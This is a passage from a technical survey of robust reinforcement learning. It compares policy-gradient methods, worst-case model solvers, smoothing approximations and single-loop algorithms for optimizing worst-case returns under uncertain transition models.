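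Two things limit what this implies for robust reinforcement learning. First, the bounds are far apart, with a constant of 2⁻²⁹ in the lower bound and 16 in the upper bound. With the general constants for two actions and γ = 0.9, they place the number of queries needed for a tolerance of 0.27 between 280 and 2.4 × 10¹². Second, the number of coordinates in the hard functions grows like 1/ε⁴, and Li and Pan do not show that worst-case returns can take this form. A policy table of fixed size might be easier to optimize.

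The bound also doesn't apply to methods that use more information. If the uncertainty set is a short list of models, the user can compute the cost and gradient under every model, including those that are not currently the worst. The prox-linear method replaces each cost with its linear approximation at π_t and chooses the next policy to minimise

max over P of [ J_P(π_t) + ∇J_P(π_t)·(π′ − π_t) ] + ‖π′ − π_t‖²/(2η).

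This is a convex problem that standard software can solve. At step 3 of the earlier run, x was 0.520 and an ordinary update overshot to 0.365. With the same step size, the prox-linear update moves to x = 0.500, where the linear approximations of the two costs cross.

*Variable Smoothing for Weakly Convex Composite Functions* (2020) lists a bound of order 1/ε² for methods of this kind, the same order as for smooth functions, though each update requires solving the convex subproblem. Davis and Drusvyatskiy report that the prox-linear method was much less sensitive to the step size than the subgradient method in experiments on other problems. The prox-linear method is probably the better choice for a handful of models, but with infinitely many models, even writing down the subproblem can be hard.

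### Sampled gradients, softmax policies and neural networks

In large problems, the user estimates the gradient from simulated trajectories. If the estimate equals a subgradient on average and its average squared length is at most L², the same inequality holds in expectation, and the order stays at 1/ε⁴. Noise makes L² larger, but the method does not need increasingly large batches of trajectories, which earlier analyses of smooth problems with constraints required. As the table shows, noise raises the order from 1/ε² to 1/ε⁴ for smooth functions, but for weakly convex functions the order is already 1/ε⁴ without noise because of the corners.

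The trajectories must be sampled from the worst-case model for the current policy. Data from the real environment would have to be reweighted, so in practice the user needs a simulator with adjustable transition probabilities. *Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Utility* analyses sampled policy gradients for a wider class of objectives, including constrained and exploration problems. Its general guarantee is also for the gradient, and its global guarantee requires a polyhedral uncertainty set.

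A softmax policy sets each action probability proportional to the exponential of an adjustable score. The scores can take any values, so the method needs no projection. The worst-case return is still a maximum of smooth functions of the scores, hence weakly convex, and the theorem applies with different constants. But a small gradient is now weaker evidence that the policy is good. In the button example, write x = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) and adjust u. The slope in u is x(1−x) times the slope in x, so at x = 0.999 it is only 0.0001, although this policy is almost the worst. A run that starts near such a policy can therefore appear to have converged for a very long time.

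For neural network policies, the proof needs each model's cost to have a bounded gradient and be ℓ-smooth in the network's weights, with the same ℓ for every model. Smooth activation functions and a bounded range of weights ensure this, though the constants may be huge. ReLU activations add corners, some of which can be shaped like −|x| at zero, which weak convexity rules out. The worst-case return then need not be weakly convex, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the run.

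Natural policy gradient methods rescale the gradient to account for how strongly the parameters affect the policy. In the softmax case, an update multiplies each action's probability by an exponential of its action value and renormalises. Two 2025 papers prove update counts of order 1/ε² for robust problems with constraints, where the policy must also keep other worst-case costs below given limits. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) uses a step size of order ε, and its guarantee holds only up to an error that more updates do not remove, though this error is small if the uncertainty set is small.

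*Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) claims that its method finds a policy that meets the constraints and is within ε of optimal, under assumptions that include one on the overlap between the models' possible transitions. Kitamura and colleagues prove that finding a nearly optimal policy for these constrained problems can be NP-hard, even with a finite sa-rectangular set of transition models. Without some such restriction, then, no method with efficient updates can solve all of these problems in on the order of 1/ε² iterations unless P = NP.

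## Finding the worst-case model accurately enough

Every update of projected subgradient descent needs a worst-case model, and so far we have assumed that the solver finds it exactly. Most solvers stop at a model whose cost is a little below the maximum. The convergence proof still holds, but this gap enters the final bound multiplied by a large constant.

### The price of an approximate model

Suppose that the solver returns a model P_t whose cost at π_t is at least Φ(π_t) − ε, and let g_t be the policy gradient under P_t. Since Φ is at least J_{P_t} everywhere and J_{P_t} is ℓ-smooth, the weak-convexity inequality still holds, loosened by ε:

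Φ(π′) ≥ Φ(π_t) − ε + g_t·(π′ − π_t) − (ℓ/2)‖π′ − π_t‖².

Wang and colleagues carry the extra term through the descent argument. Each update can now lose up to 2ℓηε of its progress, and the bound on the envelope's gradient length G_t becomes

average of G_t² ≤ 2Δ/(ηT) + 2ℓηL² + 4ℓε.

More updates shrink the first term and smaller steps shrink the second, but neither affects 4ℓε. With two actions and γ = 0.9, ℓ is 3,600, so an inner error of 0.001 makes this term 14.4. The theorem's bound on the typical gradient length then cannot fall below 3.8, however long the run. Keeping the term below 1 requires ε to be at most about 0.00007, and halving the target gradient length divides the permitted error by four.

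The solver has to return a model whose cost is close to the worst case, but that model's gradient can be far from the gradient of Φ. In the two-button problem at x = 0.515, model 1 costs 0.914 and model 2 costs 0.904. A solver with a tolerance of 0.01 may return model 2, whose slope is −0.347, although the slope of Φ is +0.315. The update then moves x away from the optimum. As x rises, the gap between the two costs soon exceeds the tolerance, and the solver has to return model 1. The excess cost at x = 0.515 is only 0.005, half the tolerance, so the error does far less harm here than the general constant suggests.

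### The double-loop method and its tolerances

Double-Loop Robust Policy Gradient (DRPG), the method of Wang and colleagues, sets a tolerance ε_t for the inner error at each update t. An inner loop searches for a model within ε_t of the worst case, and the outer loop takes one projected gradient step under that model. The tolerances must shrink by at least a factor of γ each time, so their sum never exceeds ε₀/(1−γ) and their average over T updates falls like 1/T. Early updates can therefore use crude models. The paper also claims that the policies converge to a global optimum, but this depends on more than the inner error.

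The schedule is stricter than the proof requires. With ε₀ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the tolerance drops below the rounding error of double-precision arithmetic after about 340 updates. Li and colleagues' paper on non-rectangular sets criticises the requirement that the tolerance shrink geometrically and uses a constant tolerance proportional to 1/√T instead. This is enough because the inner errors then add a term of the same order as the others. For three states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and a target gradient length of 1, their formula gives a tolerance of about 0.00002.

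Wang and colleagues tested DRPG on two kinds of problem. The first was Garnet problems, randomly generated decision processes with a chosen number of states, actions and possible successors. They used three sizes, with both sa-rectangular and s-rectangular sets, and solved 50 instances of each setup. They computed the true optimum with robust value iteration. The gap between DRPG's recorded cost and that optimum fell to zero, and the plotted band from the 5th to the 95th percentile closed as well. This is good evidence that DRPG works on rectangular sets, where dynamic programming can also solve the problem.

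The second test was an inventory problem, in which a retailer decides how much of one product to order without knowing the exact transition probabilities. DRPG reached a much lower worst-case cost than ordinary policy gradient at both step sizes tried. Ordinary policy gradient is a weak baseline because it is not designed to lower the worst-case cost.

### Finite and rectangular sets

For a finite list of models, evaluating the policy under each one takes one linear system per model and has no error beyond rounding.

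The same enumeration can fail if the set also contains mixtures of the listed models. Suppose the agent incurs a cost of 1 after two steps only if an event with probability p happens at the first step but not at the second. The expected discounted cost is 0.81p(1−p), which is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 but 0.20 at p = ½.

For rectangular sets, robust policy evaluation finds the worst case using the same sweeps as robust dynamic programming, but averages over the policy's actions instead of taking the best one. If the set is s-rectangular, the adversary maximizes over all the actions in a state jointly. When the sweeps start from V = 0, the estimates rise towards the worst-case values, and the policy's expected cost under the model chosen in the last sweep is at least as high as the last estimate. At γ = 0.9, 88 sweeps are enough to find a model within 0.001 of the worst case, whatever the number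 of states. A thousand policy updates at this fixed tolerance take 88,000 sweeps. With DRPG's shrinking tolerances, starting at 1, the same number of updates would take about 520,000 sweeps, but rounding error prevents the smallest tolerances from being reached.

Each sweep involves solving a small optimisation problem. This is a linear program when the set limits the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities, or the largest single change. For a Euclidean ball of radius b, the problem has a closed-form solution, in which the worst shift raises the expected next value by b times the Euclidean distance between V and its average. If three next states have values 0, 5 and 10 and b = 0.1, the adversary moves 0.071 of probability from the first state to the third and raises the expected value by 0.71.

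Kumar and colleagues use the fact that the worst-case model for such balls has the form P̂(s′|s,a) + b(s,a)k(s′), where P̂ is the estimated model. Every row shifts in the same direction k, by its own amount b(s,a). The formula requires radii small enough that no probability becomes negative, so it fails if P̂ assigns zero probability to a transition to a state that the shift makes less likely. This can easily happen in problems where most transitions are impossible.

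Contamination sets, in which the adversary redirects a fraction R of all transitions, are easier still. Wang and colleagues prove that the optimal robust policy is also optimal for the estimated model with the discount factor reduced to γ(1−R). With R = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, one can find this policy by solving an ordinary, non-robust problem with discount factor 0.81.

### Ascent on the transition probabilities

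The adversary can also use a gradient method. The slope of the cost in a transition probability is

∂J_P(π)/∂P(s′|s,a) = d(s) π(a|s) [ c(s,a) + γV(s′) ] / (1−γ).

Projected ascent steps along this gradient and returns to the nearest model in the set. For convex rectangular sets, Wang and colleagues prove that it comes within ε of the worst case in

32γ|S|³|A|D² / ((1−γ)⁶ε²)

steps, where D is the largest ratio of a state's visit frequency to its starting probability. D is at least 1, so for ten states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001 the bound is at least 5.8 × 10¹⁶ steps, compared with 88 sweeps of robust policy evaluation. Anyone who implements the method should also correct a slip in the printed algorithm, which returns the model with the lowest cost found. The adversary needs the highest.

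In a 2024 follow-up, Wang and colleagues replace projected ascent with Transition Mirror Ascent, which allows more general measures of distance between models. They report that it converges linearly for s-rectangular sets, as dynamic programming does, so each extra digit of accuracy takes a fixed number of further steps.

Gradient methods are more useful when the table of transition probabilities is too large to store. The 2023 paper describes the model with a few adjustable numbers:

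P(s′|s,a) proportional to P̂(s′|s,a) · exp( θ·φ(s′)/λ(s,a) ).

Here φ(s′) is a short list of features of the next state, and the adversary adjusts θ and λ. The worst case has this shape when the set limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of difference between distributions, from the estimated model. The follow-up adds a version using Gaussian mixtures for continuous state spaces, and a variant of the ascent that estimates its gradient from sampled transitions. Such a parametrisation restricts the adversary to one family of models, so even a perfect solver will underestimate the worst-case cost if the true worst case lies outside that family.

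### Sets that are not rectangular

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2013) that it is strongly NP-hard to decide whether a given policy's worst-case cost exceeds a given number when linear inequalities define the set of models and the set needn't be rectangular. So unless P = NP, no algorithm can guarantee computing the worst-case cost to high accuracy for all such sets in time polynomial in the size of the problem and the number of digits required.

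A small example shows what goes wrong. An agent starts in corridor A or corridor B with equal chance, and its actions have no effect. Each corridor has two steps. In A the agent advances at each step with probability p, and it pays 0.8 if it reaches the end. In B it advances with probability 1−p and pays 1 at the end. If it fails to advance, it leaves at no cost. The adversary chooses one p between 0 and 1 for all four steps, and at γ = 0.9 the expected discounted cost is

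0.405 [ 0.8p² + (1−p)² ].

The cost has one peak of 0.405 at p = 0 and another of 0.324 at p = 1, with a dip to 0.18 at p = 0.556. Projected ascent from an estimate of p = 0.7 climbs to p = 1 and gives a worst-case cost that is 20% too low. Robust policy evaluation gives 0.729, which is too high, because it lets the adversary choose p = 1 in A and p = 0 in B.

Li and colleagues offer two solvers for such sets. Conservative policy iteration replaces the cost with its linear approximation at the current model, finds the best model in the set for that approximation, and moves part of the way towards it. It stops when the predicted gain is at most ε, after a number of steps of order 1/ε². The cost it finds is within

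δ_d (2ε + δ_𝒫)

of the true worst case. The quantity δ_𝒫 measures non-rectangularity: it is the most that the adversary could gain, in the linear approximation, from choosing separately in each state. It is zero for s-rectangular sets. The factor δ_d is the largest ratio between a state's visit frequencies under two different models.

The bound assumes that the agent can reach any state from any other under every model in the smallest s-rectangular set containing 𝒫. The corridors violate this assumption. At p = 1 the agent never reaches the second step of corridor B, so the gradient does not reflect the benefit of lowering p at both steps. The ratio δ_d is infinite, and conservative policy iteration stops at the lower peak, as projected ascent does.

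The other solver, projected Langevin dynamics, adds random noise to every ascent step so that the search can leave a lower peak. With small steps, its long-run distribution over models has density proportional to exp(βJ_P(π)), where a larger β means less noise. In the corridor example with β = 20, the search spends nearly four times as long around p = 0 as around p = 1. With β = 160 the ratio is over 300,000, but the density in the dip between them is about ten billion times lower than at p = 1, so a search that starts near p = 1 will practically never cross to p = 0.

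The Langevin solver is guaranteed to have an error of at most δ on average, but the number of steps it needs grows exponentially with the number of uncertain parameters and faster than 1/δ⁴ as δ shrinks. A bound on the average error is enough for the policy updates because the solver's errors enter the bound for those updates linearly. Li and colleagues report that their complete method needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ policy updates to reach an excess cost of ε, but this count excludes the solver's steps. Since δ has to shrink like ε², each search takes more than the order of 1/ε⁸ steps, and the total grows faster than 1/ε¹².

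The experiments compared the Langevin method with conservative policy iteration on a five-by-five grid with four actions, evaluating a policy that moves at random. On a rectangular set, both found the same worst-case cost. On small ellipsoidal sets that were not rectangular, the Langevin method found higher costs, so conservative policy iteration had missed the worst case. On two-by-two grids the difference reached 80%. The Langevin result may also be too low, since the cost of any model in the set is only a lower bound on the worst-case cost. The 100-step Langevin runs took between 310 and 429 seconds, and conservative policy iteration took between 499 and 1,950. With one Langevin run per update, a thousand policy updates on the 25-cell grid would take about four to five days.

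One could instead enlarge the set until it is rectangular, but this adds pessimism. In a machine-replacement problem that Li and colleagues revisit, enlarging the set to an s-rectangular one led to a cost on the true model up to 30% higher than that of an approximate solution for the original set. With an sa-rectangular set, the cost was up to 60% higher.

### Norm balls that link all states

Some non-rectangular sets may be easier. Kumar and colleagues study a single ball around the estimated model, where the adversary has one budget β for changing the whole table. They observe that this ball is the union of many sa-rectangular sets, one for each way of dividing the budget into radii b(s,a). Each set has a worst case of the form P̂ + bk, so the adversary only needs to search over b and k. For 100 states and ten actions, that is 1,100 numbers instead of 100,000.

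Written for costs, their formula is

Φ(π) = J_P̂(π) + max over b and k of γ (n·b)(k·V) / (1 − γ k·W).

Here n(s,a) is the discounted count of times the policy takes action a in state s, V is the value function, and W is the value function with b as the cost. All three come from the estimated model. Under this formula, a good attack uses its budget on actions that the policy takes often and pushes the agent towards states with high costs. Because of the denominator, it also helps to push the agent towards states from which it will soon meet further perturbations.

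The paper also argues that the NP-hardness proof does not cover these balls, because that proof encodes a hard integer program in many linear constraints and a ball has only one constraint. This removes a known obstacle but does not prove that the problem is easy, and the maximisation over b and k is still not concave in general. The paper reports that solvers based on the formula clearly outperform brute-force search.

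### How a poor solver shows itself

Every model in the set gives a lower bound on Φ(π), so a weak solver can only underestimate the worst-case cost. Keeping the policy with the lowest recorded cost then favours policies at which the solver failed. DRPG's output rule has this weakness. Suppose the button problem starts at x = 1 with ε₀ = 1, which the convergence theorem permits. The solver may return model 2, under which the cost is zero. No later policy can have a recorded cost that low, so DRPG returns x = 1, the worst policy in the problem. Ranking policies by recorded cost plus tolerance avoids this, since that sum is an upper bound on Φ.

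A small change in cost between inner steps is poor evidence of accuracy. Li and colleagues ran projected ascent on Garnet problems with γ = 0.6 and stopped when a step changed the cost by less than 0.00002. The results of projected ascent still differed from those of conservative policy iteration by up to 2.5%, more than a thousand times the stopping threshold.

Another symptom is a policy that swings back and forth. Suppose a program saves time by searching for a new worst-case model only every 30 updates. In the button problem, with a step of 0.05 in x, a run that starts at x = 0.6 follows model 1 down to x = 0 within 21 updates. The recorded cost falls to zero while the true worst-case return rises to 1. The next search finds model 2, and over the following 90 updates x climbs past ½ to 1. The run then swings between the two ends forever. With an exact worst-case model at every update,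 the same step size keeps x close to ½. Overshooting with an accurate solver also makes a policy oscillate, but then the recorded costs agree with a careful re-evaluation.

The most direct test is to fix the final policy and search again from several different models, with more steps or another solver. In the corridor example, ascent from p = 0.3 finds the cost of 0.405 that ascent from p = 0.7 missed. The increase is a lower bound on the first solver's error. The program can then add the new model to a list and evaluate every later policy under it, which requires solving one linear system per update. If the new search finds nothing worse, a non-rectangular set may still contain a worse model. Robust policy evaluation on the enlarged rectangular set gives an upper bound on the worst-case cost. In the corridor example this bound is 0.729, so the true value is between 0.405 and 0.729.

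## Replacing the worst case by a smooth approximation

Because Φ has corners, the subgradient method has to take short steps. Descending on a smooth function that stays close to Φ can avoid this. The Moreau envelope is one such function, but computing its gradient requires solving an optimisation problem at every policy. Other smooth approximations take less computation, but they either shift the optimum or add settings that the user has to tune.

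### A soft maximum

For a list of N models with costs J₁, …, J_N, the log-sum-exp function with temperature σ > 0 is

Φ_σ(π) = σ log( exp(J₁(π)/σ) + … + exp(J_N(π)/σ) ).

The sum is at least its largest term and at most N times that term, so

Φ(π) ≤ Φ_σ(π) ≤ Φ(π) + σ log N.

A policy that minimises Φ_σ therefore has a worst-case return within σ log N of the best possible. For 100 models and σ = 0.01, this bound is 0.046.

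The gradient of Φ_σ is a weighted average of all N policy gradients, with weights proportional to exp(Jᵢ/σ). Models that nearly tie for the highest cost share the weight, and a model whose cost is many multiples of σ lower has almost no influence.

The second derivative of Φ_σ along any direction is the weighted average of the models' second derivatives plus 1/σ times the weighted variance of their slopes. The first term lies between −ℓ and ℓ, and the second lies between 0 and L²/σ. So Φ_σ is still ℓ-weakly convex, and its upward curvature is at most ℓ + L²/σ. Φ_σ replaces each corner of Φ with a bend that gets sharper as σ shrinks.

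In the two-button problem, the two models have equal weights at x = ½. Their slopes are ±0.331, with variance 0.109, and both second derivatives are −1.082. The second derivative of Φ_σ there is therefore

−1.082 + 0.109/σ.

This is positive only for σ below about 0.101. Above that, the true optimum is a local maximum of the smoothed objective.

| σ | Second derivative at ½ | Where Φ_σ is lowest | True worst-case return there |
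|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.85 | 0.5 | 0.909 |
| 0.05 | 1.10 | 0.5 | 0.909 |
| 0.11 | −0.09 | 0.29 and 0.71 | 0.961 |
| 0.20 | −0.54 | 0.015 and 0.985 | 0.998 |

At σ = 0.2, minimising the smoothed objective gives nearly the worst policy in the problem. The bias bound still holds, but it rules out no policy, because it only limits the excess to 0.139 and no policy here has an excess above 0.091.

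A very small σ is safe, but gradient descent may again fail to settle. With a constant step, it settles at a minimum only if the step times the second derivative is below 2. For the earlier step of 0.5 in x, σ must therefore be above 0.022. At σ = 0.05, the run that never settled on Φ goes from 0.600 to 0.551, 0.524, 0.511, 0.505 and 0.502. After these five steps its worst-case return is 0.0007 above the minimum, whereas the run on Φ was still 0.008 above it.

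Because this problem is symmetric, x = ½ is stationary for every σ. In general, the tied models have slopes of different sizes, and the minimizer of Φ_σ shifts by an amount roughly proportional to σ.

Smoothing does not improve the general convergence rate when we measure progress by the envelope's gradient. The gradient of Φ_σ is a subgradient of Φ up to an error of σ log N, so it behaves like the gradient of an approximately worst model. The bound on the squared norm of the envelope's gradient includes this error multiplied by 4ℓ, so reaching a norm of ε requires σ of order ε². The curvature of Φ_σ is then of order 1/ε². Gradient descent needs a number of updates proportional to the curvature divided by ε², which is of order 1/ε⁴, the same as without smoothing.

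### Smoothing inside the Bellman equation

A list of models is hopeless for contamination sets, where the adversary redirects a fraction R of every transition. With 12 states and 6 actions, it can pick a different target state for each of 72 state-action pairs, which makes 12⁷² extreme models. Wang and Zou smooth a much smaller maximum. The adversary's best target is always the state with the highest value, so the robust Bellman equation contains a maximum over states only, and they replace that maximum with a log-sum-exp:

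V_σ(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) [ c(s,a) + γ(1−R) Σ_{s′} P̂(s′|s,a) V_σ(s′) ] + γR σ log Σ_{s′} exp(V_σ(s′)/σ).

Here P̂ is the estimated model. In their paper, σ is the inverse of the temperature used here. They avoid the more familiar softmax average of the values because with it the Bellman update is no longer a contraction, so repeated sweeps might not converge.

The bias is at most γRσ log|S| / (1−γ). With 12 states, γ = 0.9 and R = 0.1, this bound is 2.24σ. A log-sum-exp over all 12⁷² models would have a bias bound of 179σ, and the sum has too many terms for a computer to evaluate.

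The gradient has the same form as without smoothing, except that redirected visits start from a weighted mix of states instead of the single worst one. When rooms A and B in the earlier example tie, steps against this gradient lower the cost in both at once instead of alternating between them.

With σ = ε(1−γ)/(2γR log|S|), Wang and Zou prove that some iterate is within 3ε of the optimum after on the order of 1/ε³ updates. Their analysis takes a number of updates proportional to the curvature divided by ε², and the curvature is of order 1/ε. The sharper argument given earlier for smooth costs requires only the curvature divided by ε, so it should reduce the order to 1/ε². The bound derived earlier for plain subgradient steps was of order 1/ε³ when the excess cost is at most a constant times the envelope's gradient. So smoothing improves the guarantee in problems where small gradients imply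 good policies.

They also give a version that learns from samples. It needs on the order of 1/ε⁷ samples, because each of the 1/ε³ updates uses about 1/ε⁴ to estimate the robust action values. All samples come from the estimated model, since the method needs no information about the adversary except which states have high values. However, some trajectories have to start in the state with the highest estimated cost, so the user needs a simulator that can start in any state.

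The smoothing experiments used a randomly generated problem with 12 states and 6 actions. A temperature of 1 gave poor results, while at lower temperatures the method behaved like the unsmoothed one. This shows that a small σ does little harm, but not that smoothing speeds anything up. In other experiments, robust policy gradient reached better worst-case returns than ordinary policy gradient on two random problems and a taxi-routing benchmark. A robust actor-critic method, which learns a policy and its action values together, also reached better worst-case returns than ordinary actor-critic on a problem with 30 states and 20 actions, using small neural networks for both the policy and the values. On the taxi benchmark it also beat robust adversarial reinforcement learning, which trains an agent and an adversary in turn.

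For policy tables, the reduction by Wang and colleagues to an ordinary problem with a smaller discount factor makes all of this unnecessary. It works because the adversary's term in the Bellman equation is the same for every state and action, so it cannot change which action is best. The same reasoning applies to the smoothed equation. Let U(s) be the ordinary value of a policy under P̂ with discount factor γ(1−R). Solving the smoothed equation gives

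V_σ(s) = U(s) + γR/(1−γ) · σ log Σ_{s′} exp(U(s′)/σ).

This increases with every U(s′), and one policy minimises U in all states at once, so that policy is optimal at every temperature. The poor result at temperature 1 therefore can't come from a shifted optimum. The remaining explanations are slower progress towards the optimum or bias in the smoothed objective. With a neural network, there may be no single set of weights that is best in every state, so the equivalence can fail.

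### Charging the adversary for leaving a nominal model

The log-sum-exp function is also the value of a game in which an adversary chooses weights w on the models to maximize Σ wᵢJᵢ plus σ times the entropy of w. The entropy term rewards the adversary for spreading its choice over several models. One can instead penalize the adversary for moving away from a nominal model P₀, usually the estimate from data.

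Kitamura and colleagues describe a version that uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence. At every step, the adversary pays τ times the sum, over all actions in the current state, of the divergence of its next-state distribution from the nominal one. If it may otherwise choose any distributions, its best choice is

P(s′|s,a) ∝ P₀(s′|s,a) · exp( γ π(a|s) V(s′)/τ ),

where V is the value function of the penalised problem. This is exponential tilting: the adversary raises the probability of costly states, by more when their values are higher or the penalty is lower. Suppose that an action leads to a state with value 10 with nominal probability 0.1, and otherwise to a state with value 0. If γ = 0.9 and the agent takes the action half of the time, the tilted probability is 0.109 at τ = 45, 0.232 at τ = 4.5 and 0.909 at τ = 1. If the agent always takes the action, τ = 4.5 gives 0.451, because the same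 charge now buys more extra cost.

If the start distribution covers every state, this worst-case model is unique, because the divergence is strictly convex and the penalty applies even to actions that the agent never takes. The penalised objective then has a gradient at every policy, by Danskin's theorem. Uniqueness also ensures that every stationary policy is optimal for the penalised problem, as a later section explains.

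For sets that link different states, one can subtract (τ/2)‖P − P₀‖² from the cost. If the set is convex and τ is large enough, the adversary's problem becomes strictly concave and has a single solution. The required τ depends on the curvature of the cost as a function of P, for which Wang and colleagues prove a general bound of 2γ|S|²/(1−γ)³, or 180,000 for ten states at γ = 0.9. With a penalty that large and two actions, the adversary can't profitably move more than 0.005 from P₀, measured over the whole transition table, so the user would in effect be solving the nominal problem. Much smaller values of τ often work, but without a guarantee in advance.

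The two-button problem shows how a penalty moves the optimum. Let the adversary choose the probability θ that the first button is the costly one at each press, and let it pay (τ/2)(θ − θ₀)². The cost is concave in θ, so any positive τ makes the worst case unique. With a nominal value of θ₀ = ½, the best policy stays at x = ½ for every τ. With θ₀ = 0.7, it moves to

x = 0.5 − 0.3025τ.

At θ = ½ both buttons are equally bad, so by choosing it the adversary can always get 0.909 − 0.02τ, whatever the policy. At the x in the formula, the adversary can do no better, so no policy has a lower penalised cost. At τ = 0.1 the policy is x = 0.470, with a true worst-case return of 0.919. At τ = 1 it is x = 0.198, with a true worst-case return of 0.976. Once τ exceeds 1.65 the agent never presses the first button, which is optimal for the nominal model but has a worst-case return of 1. A smaller τ reduces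 the bias, but it also makes the bend sharper, as a low temperature does, because the curvature near the optimum is about 0.44/τ.

A heavy penalty can also make the adversary miss the true worst case. In the corridor example, the cost has peaks of 0.405 at p = 0 and 0.324 at p = 1. Subtracting (p − 0.7)², which is the penalty with τ = 2, makes the adversary's problem concave, so gradient ascent always finds the maximum. But that maximum is at p = 1, the lower peak, because p = 0 is too far from the nominal value.

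The penalised problem also bounds the cost under any model that the adversary may choose: it is at most the penalised worst-case value plus the penalty for that model. The worst-case return Φ(π) gives no bound for models outside 𝒫. The penalised bound suits a user who trusts models less the further they are from the estimate, but not one who has a set that contains the true model 95% of the time and wants a bound for all of it. A further limitation of the Kullback–Leibler version is that a transition with nominal probability zero stays impossible, however small τ is.

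### Moving the policy and the model together

The double-loop method searches for a worst-case model before every policy update. A single-loop method avoids this search by taking one gradient step on the policy and one on the model in each round. Without further changes, these updates can cycle instead of converging.

In the two-button problem with a free choice of θ, the solution is x = ½ and θ = ½. Suppose the agent starts at x = 0.6 and the adversary at θ = ½. Because the agent prefers the first button, the adversary raises θ, which makes that button worse. The agent then lowers x. By the time x falls to ½, θ is well above ½, so the agent keeps lowering x. Once x is below ½, the adversary starts to lower θ, but it too overshoots ½.

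The cost here depends only on the product (x − ½)(θ − ½), so if both players move simultaneously with infinitely small steps, they circle the solution at a constant distance. With finite steps, they drift outward. If each player uses a step of 0.1, the distance grows by about 0.2% per round near the solution. One lap takes about 95 rounds and ends 23% farther out. If the adversary moves after seeing the agent's new policy, the outward drift stops, to a first approximation, but the circling continues. Wang and colleagues give such instabilities as the drawback of single-loop methods. They mention the usual remedy, which is to use very different step sizes for the two players so that one can almost fully adjust to the other's changes.

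Lin and colleagues damp the motion instead. Their method, Single-Loop Robust Policy Gradient (SRPG), keeps a slowly moving average of each player's past choices, π̄ for the policy and P̄ for the model, and uses the function

χ = J_P(π) + (r₁/2)‖π − π̄‖² − (r₂/2)‖P − P̄‖².

With r₁ and r₂ large enough, χ is convex in the policy and concave in the model. Each round has four steps:

1. Take a projected gradient step on χ to lower it in π.
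2. Take a projected gradient step on χ to raise it in P, using the new policy.
3. Move π̄ a fraction β₁ of the way towards the new policy.
4. Move P̄ a fraction β₂ of the way towards the new model.

The method returns one of the averages π̄ from the run, chosen at random. Unlike a penalty around a fixed nominal model, the quadratic terms do not move the solution. If the run converges, π equals π̄ and P equals P̄, so both terms and their gradients are zero. In the button example, with steps of 0.1, r₁ = r₂ = 1 and β₁ = β₂ = 0.1, the iterates near the solution spiral inward instead of circling it, and their distance from it halves about every 120 rounds.

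For convex s-rectangular sets, Lin and colleagues prove that some policy π̄ comes within ε of its proximal point after on the order of 1/ε⁴ rounds, which makes it nearly stationary. They state the same rate for reaching an excess cost of ε, but that result relies on the flawed dominance proof mentioned earlier. Dominance does hold for sa-rectangular sets.

The plain method needs the same order of policy updates, but that count leaves out the search for a worst-case model. Lin and colleagues estimate that the double-loop method needs at least 1/ε² model updates per policy update, and so 1/ε⁶ in total. That estimate holds if the inner solver is projected gradient ascent. With robust policy evaluation, which is available for all the sets their theorem covers, the inner search needs only on the order of log(1/ε) sweeps.

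The same caveat applies to their experiments, which compare SRPG with the double-loop method using projected ascent, stopped after at most 200 inner steps. Averaged over ten starting points, SRPG lowered the worst-case return faster on all eight tasks with randomly generated problems, half of them s-rectangular and half sa-rectangular. But the budget of at most 1,000 updates included model updates, so if the inner loop uses all 200 steps, the double-loop method can change its policy only about five times. The tuning was also uneven, since the listed options allow 225 combinations of step sizes and averaging fractions for SRPG and nine for the double-loop method.

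The second set of experiments is more relevant to large problems, where the table of transition probabilities is too big for exact evaluation. In an inventory problem with a parametrised model, the double-loop method oscillated, while SRPG settled after small early fluctuations. Lin and colleagues then parametrised the policy as well and measured running times on seven problem sizes, from 200 to 500 states and 20 to 50 actions. They ran the double-loop method for 15,000 updates and timed how long SRPG took to reach the same objective value. SRPG was between 2.4 and 15.3 times faster. The speedup had no simple relation to problem size. With 300 states, it was 2.7 times for 20 actions, 2.9 for 30 and 15.3 for 50. These ratios may overstate SRPG's advantage, since the double-loop method could have come close to its final value well before its run ended.

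### Choosing a method

The plain subgradient method is a sensible default when an exact worst-case model can be computed quickly, as it can for rectangular sets of moderate size. It has no bias, and its only setting is the step size. If the policy oscillates, reducing the step size is easier to justify than changing the objective.

Log-sum-exp suits a short list of models. The program has to evaluate every model anyway to find the worst, so the extra work is one policy gradient per model. Setting σ = ε/log N guarantees that the smoothed optimum is within ε of the true one. A user can start with a larger σ for speed and then reduce it, but should track the true worst-case return, which is the largest of the N computed costs. If it rises while Φ_σ falls, σ is too large. The prox-linear method described earlier uses the same information and keeps the original objective, but it solves a convex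 problem at every update.

A penalty is the right choice when the aim is to give distant models less weight. Using it only for smoothing is risky, because a τ that is too large gives the non-robust answer and nothing in the run indicates this. Evaluating the final policy without the penalty reveals the problem.

SRPG makes most sense when each search for a worst-case model takes a lot of computation, particularly with parametrised models. It has six settings: two step sizes, two averaging fractions and the weights r₁ and r₂. Its current model may be far from the worst case for its current policy, so the cost it records during the run is not the worst-case return. The user has to run a separate worst-case search to evaluate the policies worth keeping.

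Smoothing removes corners but not bad local minima. In the two-model problem from Kitamura and colleagues, the stationary policy at 0.505 is a strict local minimum of Φ, even though there is a better policy at 0.1. Log-sum-exp changes Φ by at most 0.69σ in this problem, so for small σ the smoothed objective still has a local minimum close to the worse policy, and gradient descent that starts nearby will stay near it.

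## Why a stationary policy can be far from optimal

Projected subgradient descent ends near a stationary policy for every compact uncertainty set. With a single model, a stationary policy is optimal if the start distribution covers every state. Several papers from 2023 onwards claimed that this also holds for the worst-case return. In 2026, Kitamura and colleagues refuted the general claim with a counterexample that has three states and two models.

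### Gradient dominance under one model

For a policy π and a model P, let

G_P(π) = max over π′ in Π of ∇J_P(π)·(π − π′).

This is the largest cost reduction that the gradient at π predicts for a switch to another policy. It is zero if π is stationary and positive otherwise. Gradient dominance means that the true excess cost is at most a constant times this prediction:

J_P(π) − min J_P ≤ D · G_P(π), with D = 1 / ((1−γ) μ_min),

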